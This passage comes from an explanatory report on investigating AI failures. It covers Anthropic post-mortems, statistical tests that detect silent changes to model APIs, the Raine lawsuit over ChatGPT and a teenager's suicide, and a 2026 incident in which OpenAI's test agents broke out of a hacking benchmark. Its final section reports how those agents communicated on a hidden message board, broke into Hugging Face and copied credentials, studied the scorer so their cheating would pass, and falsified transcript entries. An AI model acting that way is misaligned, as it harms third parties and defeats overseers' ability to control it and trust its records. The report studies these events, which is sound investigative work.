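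Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups. These checks missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score changes little. The results were also noisy. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made the same day. The faults affected different models on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

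Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The rules are worth having, but they mean that a provider may be unable to examine the answer that caused harm unless the customer kept a copy and shares it.

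The compiler bug also shows why counterfactual replay can mislead. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on what the computer had done just before and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An investigator who reran a request that had led to harm and received a good answer would have had only weak evidence that the original system was working properly.

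Anthropic published another post-mortem in April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all of them in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It told users about this change, and reversed it on 7 April.
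- On 26 March, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

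Customers who reached the same models through the API were unaffected, so testing the API would have revealed nothing. Anthropic's own staff had trouble reproducing the memory bug because two unrelated experiments hid it. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave its newest model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code with enough surrounding code for context, and the model found the bug.

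User complaints prompted the investigation in both of Anthropic's cases. Neither company's post-mortem describes having to answer to a regulator or court. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits in April 2026, which was modest compensation.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer cannot inspect the provider's servers but can send prompts and compare the answers. The difficulty is that language models choose words partly at random, so two answers to one prompt usually differ even when nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. They ask whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The test has four steps:

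1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each, both from a trusted reference and from the service under test. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten continuations of each from either side.
2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. It adds the average number of matches within each collection, then subtracts twice the average between the collections. The result is a distance, which should be near zero if the two sources are the same.
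3. The program mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. It repeats this many times. This is called a permutation test.
4. The tester reports a difference if very few of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one.

Suppose that two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the service, but an answer from the reference matches one from the service at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.4 per cent, which means that chance would rarely produce a distance this large. The tester can do this with existing answers from the reference, which is essential if the provider has already withdrawn the old version.

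*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and tried to detect models that had been compressed or watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern. Power varied widely, with a median of 77.4 per cent. The test always caught a heavily compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but it flagged a lightly compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 9B only 6 per cent of the time, no more often than it flagged the original. One reason is that the test checks each position in the text separately and can miss changes in how words combine.

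In "Model Equality Testing" (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024 against the model files Meta had published. Eleven differed from Meta's files. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of these services was about as far from the original as a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper declares this interest, and its code and data are public, so others can check the result.

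A failed test shows that there is a difference but not what caused it. A pass is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service.

Models such as GPT-4o pose a more basic problem because OpenAI has not published the model file. The only possible reference is the service's earlier answers, so somebody must have collected them before the change.

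### Cheaper ways to keep watch

Collecting those answers regularly used to be expensive. One attempt to run standard benchmarks on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and requesting a single token (a word or part of a word). Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, but their averages shift when the model changes, which a permutation test can detect. The method could detect a single step of further training.

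The researchers used it to monitor 189 services hourly for more than four months. Checking so often raises the risk of false alarms, so they counted only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, about one for every 14 months of monitoring a service. Of these, 34 affected models whose files are public, where customers might expect the most stability. None affected the 19 OpenAI services in the sample. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

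Only 23 per cent of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities that this method needs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes without them. They set the model to always choose the most likely token, then search for short prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. The answer switches between the two when these prompts are repeated, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie.

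Suppose a model has been answering a prompt with one of two words, each half the time. If nothing has changed, three new answers will all be the same word a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of getting three matching answers to every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Fifteen very short requests can therefore give strong evidence of a change. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an announcement by Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

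*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for customers who suspect that a reseller is charging them for one model and supplying a cheaper one. The tester repeatedly asks for simple choices, such as a random number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint that the tester can compare with a stored one. If the tester has fingerprints of other models, the test can also suggest which one the reseller substituted.

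| Method | What the tester sends | Cost | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 requests for longer answers | Under $1 a test, or about $146 a year if hourly | Earlier answers or a published model file |
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | About $0.14 a year if hourly | A service that returns probabilities |
| Tied prompts | Five short prompts, three times each | About $2.20 a year if hourly | Prompts with near-ties, which 78% of services tested had |
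| Choice fingerprints | 250 simple questions | $0.003 to $0.048 a test | A stored fingerprint of the right model |

The yearly costs assume the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At these prices, cost is no longer a good reason to leave a service unmonitored.

None of the four methods can identify the cause of a change by itself. Miao and colleagues found that a new system prompt or setting can make an unchanged model fail their test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could evade testing by recognising unusual test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Other obstacles may be unintentional. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there impossible.

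These tests also work best when a change affects every request. When Anthropic's routing fault began, a tester who sent 250 independent requests would have received about two degraded answers, too few to reveal the fault. With sticky routing, which tends to send a user's requests to the same server, the tester might have received none.

### How a changed habit looked like lost ability

Establishing that a model has become worse takes more work than establishing that its answers have changed. In July 2023, when many people already suspected that GPT-4 was declining, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions. Each version had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse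 over Time*.

All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a program could have scored 100 per cent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Both seemed to be guessing. Even when the March version wrote out its working, it listed the possible factors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

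Chen and colleagues revised their study in response and added 500 composite numbers chosen at random. Their figures for GPT-4 give this breakdown:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes labelled correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites labelled correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The fall from 84 to 51 per cent is much smaller than the original one. The March version did better on these composites than on the critics' set, probably because most random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot. Much of the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 seems to come from how they responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0.

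AI as Normal Technology distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it lost an ability, because the March version had hardly shown that it could test for primes. A business that depended on the step-by-step prompt could still have suffered losses. It would have a sound complaint about the changed behaviour, but would weaken it by alleging that the model had become less intelligent.

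The study's programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting around the code. According to a reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology, the revised study found that GPT-4's score rose from 50 to 70 per cent when the formatting was removed. The formatting mattered to anyone whose software ran the answers automatically, but it did not mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

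### Proving a change months later

A customer who discovers a harm in October and suspects a change in July needs records made before July. The most obvious record is the version identifier that the service returned with each answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all offered dated or numbered versions. Many customers instead use an *alias*, a general name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine providers published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. A customer should therefore request a specific version where possible and save the identifier that the service returns.

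Users must still trust the provider that the identifier is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders confirm that the version it named was the version that produced the response. Replicate, a hosting company, has a better system. It labels each deployed model with a *content hash*, a code calculated from the model's files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A customer who recorded the hash could later check that the model was identical. But a hash of the model would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 faults, because those arose in the servers and software that ran the model.

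Saved outputs can reveal such faults. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her saved session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later explanation. Anthropic did not confirm all her claims. Records of ordinary work can mislead because the work itself changes. If someone starts a harder project in March, the model may look worse that month.

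Fixed test prompts remove that problem. A customer could send the same 25 prompts ten times each every week, with the same settings and through the same product that its staff use, and store every answer with its date and version identifier. The prompts should resemble the customer's real work and include questions with different correct answers, so that a model that always says yes does not appear accurate. The customer should check the contract first, because the terms of six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products.

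After a harm, the customer could run a permutation test on answers from before and after the suspected date. Comparing every week with every other would produce false alarms, so the customer should choose the dates from other evidence, such as when complaints began, or require a much lower p-value. If the test finds a difference, the customer can use the stored answers to check whether the new ones are worse for the purpose in question.

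Chatbot users are in a weaker position. *Silent Updates* found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated model version the chatbot was running. A user can save the conversation and note the time, but only the provider's deployment records could establish which model, system prompt and server produced the responses.

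## Lawsuits over chatbots: when the expected behaviour is itself disputed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, so they have a long record of the model's answers, which most users of a hosted model lack after a harm. They and OpenAI still disagree about whether the model departed from its expected behaviour, because they disagree about what the expected behaviour was.

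Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI developed and deployed the model, GPT-4o. Nobody was supervising the conversations, so the case has no operator.

### What the parents allege

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC set out the conversations and allege that ChatGPT validated his despair, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family.

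OpenAI has software that scores messages for signs of self-harm. The parents say it flagged 377 of the messages, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. The parents contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the text of copyrighted books.

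The rising number of flags is better evidence of a crisis than any single score, since fewer than half of the flagged messages scored above 50 per cent. It is less clear what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. Fortune (2025) reported the 377 figure the day after the parents first sued, before they could have used the court to obtain OpenAI's internal records. Their lawyers may have run Adam's saved messages through the scoring tool that OpenAI offers to developers. If so, the scores show that OpenAI could have detected these messages, but only its own logs can show whether it did.

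The amended complaint also argues that OpenAI weakened its published rules before Adam died:

| Rules | What they required |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Try to prevent imminent harm; do not encourage or enable self-harm; never change or quit the conversation |

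The February revision also left self-harm off the list of disallowed content. The parents interpret the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. The rule would probably have covered a request for a suicide method, but not necessarily a message from someone who felt hopeless.

The parents also describe each revision of the Model Spec as a reprogramming of ChatGPT, but publishing a new version does not by itself change a model already in use. They point out that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, but it could have grown without any change in the model. To connect the February revision with his conversations, they would need OpenAI's training and deployment records.

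They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update it began to release on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam died. The admission therefore does not establish that the version he used was too flattering, though it may have been.

### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. They added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

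OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company as attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also blamed a "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

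In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the parents quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

A hundred referrals to help are important evidence for OpenAI, but they do not by themselves show that the answers were safe. A court also has to know what else those answers contained and what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. The parents say it often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. Both sides' descriptions could be accurate, because the record contains thousands of messages.

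No court has decided who is liable. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. More families have sued since, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that they are still finding out, in a San Francisco courtroom, whether the law can hold the company responsible.

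### The competing baselines

Even if a jury accepted the parents' account of the conversations, the answer to whether ChatGPT deviated would depend on the baseline it used:

| Baseline | Expected behaviour | Result on the parents' account |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse content promoting self-harm | ChatGPT departed from them, but OpenAI had already replaced them |
| Model Spec on staying engaged | Never quit the conversation | ChatGPT complied |
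| Model Spec on self-harm | Do not encourage or enable it | ChatGPT departed from it |
| OpenAI's single-question tests | A safe answer every time | ChatGPT did worse than its test score |
| OpenAI's tests with longer conversations | A safe answer about three-quarters of the time | Some unsafe answers were to be expected |
| Terms of use | Users must not seek help with self-harm | Adam broke the terms; they set no standard for ChatGPT |
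| A reasonable user's expectations | For a jury to decide | ChatGPT probably fell short |

The two kinds of test come from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the parents, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5 per cent in tests with several rounds of conversation. If a user had ten conversations as difficult as the longer tests, each with an independent 26.5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one unsafe answer would be 1 − 0.735¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. Adam's conversations were not independent, and may not have been as difficult as the tests. Still, such a score points more to a deficient risk envelope than to a model that unexpectedly left it.

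OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam died, so an investigator would have to find out when the company first ran the longer tests. If OpenAI had tested the model only with single questions before release, it had not measured the model's safety in the kind of conversation Adam was having. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which should provide a better baseline for later cases.

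The parents' strongest standard for judging ChatGPT's behaviour is OpenAI's own rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, which was in force when Adam died. The parents argue that this rule contradicted the instruction never to quit the conversation, but ChatGPT could have kept talking to Adam without discussing methods. If it discussed methods, as the parents allege, it broke the rule, even if OpenAI was right to abandon flat refusals.

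The terms of use are a poor baseline for ChatGPT's behaviour because they govern the customer's. They might reduce OpenAI's share of the blame if Adam deliberately evaded its safeguards. But OpenAI can hardly claim it couldn't foresee someone discussing suicide with ChatGPT, because the Model Spec gave instructions for that situation. The February 2025 version listed "providing self-harm instructions" as a way the assistant might cause harm.

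No law makes the Model Spec a legal standard, though a court can use it as evidence of what OpenAI intended and which dangers it knew about. If courts treated every departure from a published specification as a breach, companies would have a reason to write vague specifications or stop publishing them. A test based on users' expectations reduces that incentive, because it would still apply to a company that published nothing.

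### Three kinds of defect

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case alleged all three kinds of defect that American product liability law recognises. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, and the maker is liable for it even if it took every possible care. A *design defect* is a fault in the design itself. A *failure to warn* means the maker did not tell people about a danger that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced.

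The Raines claim a design defect and a failure to warn. They do not claim a manufacturing defect, the kind of defect closest to a departure from expected behaviour, and they state that the death "was not a glitch". If ChatGPT did what its rules required, the people who wrote the rules are at fault. The family's lawyers told Ostrovsky (2025) that the amended complaint changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

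A manufacturing-defect claim would also be awkward for plaintiffs. The usual example is one bad item from a production line, whereas OpenAI gave the same model to millions of people. Training can produce a model that violates its specification for every user, and it is unclear whether a court would call that a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

California, like Florida, lets plaintiffs prove a design defect under either a consumer-expectations test or a risk-benefit test. California's risk-benefit test is unusually favourable to plaintiffs because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

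The parents can point to OpenAI's earlier refusal rule as a safer design that the company had already used. OpenAI could reply that a flat refusal might make someone in distress feel rejected and less willing to seek help elsewhere. There was at least one middle option, which a group of clinicians publicly recommended in September 2025. Under their proposal, ChatGPT would respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

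The warning claim depends partly on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards could weaken. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It therefore knew by August 2025, but the statement does not establish whether it knew in April. In its terms, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information. That is a warning about accuracy, and a parent could not learn from it that the protections may fail after months of use.

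### Whether a chatbot is a product

All these claims assume that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the 12 cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Courts have often been reluctant to extend those theories to words and ideas. If a book contains bad advice, for example, the reader usually cannot sue the publisher as the maker of a defective product.

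In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

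The distinction between features and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the app. It is much harder to apply to a language model's answers, which are expression but also the direct result of how the company trained the model. The Raines criticise both ChatGPT's features, namely its memory of personal details and its failure to end conversations, and what it wrote.

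In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling, which does not bind California's courts. The European Union has answered part of the question by counting software as a product in its new product liability directive.

### The states' lawsuits

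State attorneys general have instead used OpenAI's public statements as the baseline. Florida sued in June 2026 with ten consumer-protection claims and sought to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In September, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

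Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

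OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. In a separate Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

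A state that sues over misleading claims usually does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can compare the company's public statements with its internal test results. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed frequent failures in long conversations, the discrepancy would be relevant whether or not the model had followed the Model Spec. The state would need OpenAI's internal records to show the discrepancy, and a general promise of safety is harder to disprove than a stated error rate.

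### What the conversations can establish

Adam's chats are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, when it referred him to help and how its answers changed over time. With OpenAI's logs, they could also establish what the company's classifiers detected. They cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

California, like Florida, generally requires only that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are therefore relevant but not decisive, since a product can worsen an existing danger. Answers that gave him practical information, or discouraged him from turning to his family, would be stronger evidence of causation than the hours he spent talking to the chatbot.

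Counterfactual replay is less useful here than in a car crash investigation. If OpenAI has kept the right version of GPT-4o, engineers could rerun a particular message to see how the model would have answered under the 2022 rule. They could not continue the conversation, because a different answer would have changed what Adam wrote next. Nobody can simulate whether he would have spoken to his parents, used another chatbot or done the same thing.

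Counting deaths among users does not show whether a chatbot affected their risk of suicide. The parents cite Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. Any service with hundreds of millions of users would lose some of them to suicide even if it had no effect on the risk. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different versions of the chatbot or different safeguards. That comparison would reveal more about the average effect than about the effect on one person.

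### Keeping conversations and protecting privacy

A comparison like that would require the conversations of many people who are not involved in any lawsuit. Lawyers trying to prove that OpenAI knew of a wider problem may want the same records. Users often tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and someone may still recognise them after their names are removed.

If companies have no duty to keep conversations, the evidence can easily disappear. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. If Adam had deleted his chats on the day he died, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased its copies by mid-May, three months before his parents sued.

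Keeping users' conversations has drawbacks too. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this overrode the choices of users who had no part in the dispute. Its duty to keep new conversations under the order ended that September.

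Plaintiffs also disagree about whether people should review users' chats. The Raines say that OpenAI could have flagged Adam's messages for a person to read. In September 2026, two other users brought a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI could reasonably treat messages that suggest immediate danger differently from ordinary ones, but it would have to tell users in advance, and some people in distress might then say less.

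A limited archive would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could keep conversations with repeated high self-harm scores for a year or two, encrypted and closed to its staff, and open them only for the user, the user's estate or a court. These are among the most sensitive conversations it holds, so a leak would do serious harm. For all other chats, it could delete the text but keep the model version, the system prompt and the date. Those records reveal little about the user, and a family with its own copy of a conversation could use them to establish which model wrote it and which rules were in force.

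## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: investigating agents whose records may be false

In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, the saved conversations are fairly reliable, and the parties mostly dispute what the chatbot should have written. Investigators of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had less reliable evidence, because some of the systems had altered the records of what they did. It was clear, however, that the systems had broken their instructions.

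These systems were *agents*, language models that work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into practice software. Hundreds of the agents left the bounds of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they copied private code and login credentials. The test was internal and did not involve a product in use, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The incident matters here because it harmed another company and because outsiders published a detailed account of how they reconstructed what the agents did.

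OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified weakness in the practice software, and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

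About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

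OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

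| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board and the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
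| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

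The events before 11 July were near misses. In early July OpenAI fixed the security flaw that the agents had used, but OpenAI admits in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI had learned that its agents were cooperating to escape their limits, and it restarted the tests within two days.

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own models were involved. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two companies made the connection when they compared evidence. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI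 server. Hugging Face's decision to go public was especially useful because European reporting rules may not cover the research model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. But staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so a more important change is OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

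### Reconstructing a week from transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

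OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the attack. Investigators could use this set to study the attackers, but not to determine how many agents stayed out of the attack or what else agents used the board for. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board, some of which were also in the first set. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" on that visit. A report written after the first two days would probably have been wrong in important ways.

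To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the dataset covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The true share could plausibly have been as low as 97 per cent even if the investigators had traced every sampled message, and as low as 92 per cent if they had traced 97 of them.

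This check could not reveal messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had enough control of the system that they could feasibly have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, though the investigators believe these were a small minority.

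The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Twenty is enough to expose a large systematic error, so the order of events several hours apart is probably right. Relying on the estimates to decide which of two agents acted first would be risky if they acted within a few minutes of each other. By comparison, the Uber car's log timed events to a fraction of a second.

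### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, a harmless command should have returned one word, but the transcript showed another.

The true figure is probably higher than 96, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. An agent might also have falsified its transcript without leaving a trace. The investigators think this unlikely because they would then expect to see some attempts that were better than the crude tests but still detectable, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that such attempts would have appeared in the records they had.

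In every case the investigators saw, the reasoning text about altering transcripts was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer, but OpenAI had never set up that check. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from the company's human workers, which goes further than this evidence. A false entry can still mislead a human investigator, whatever its purpose.

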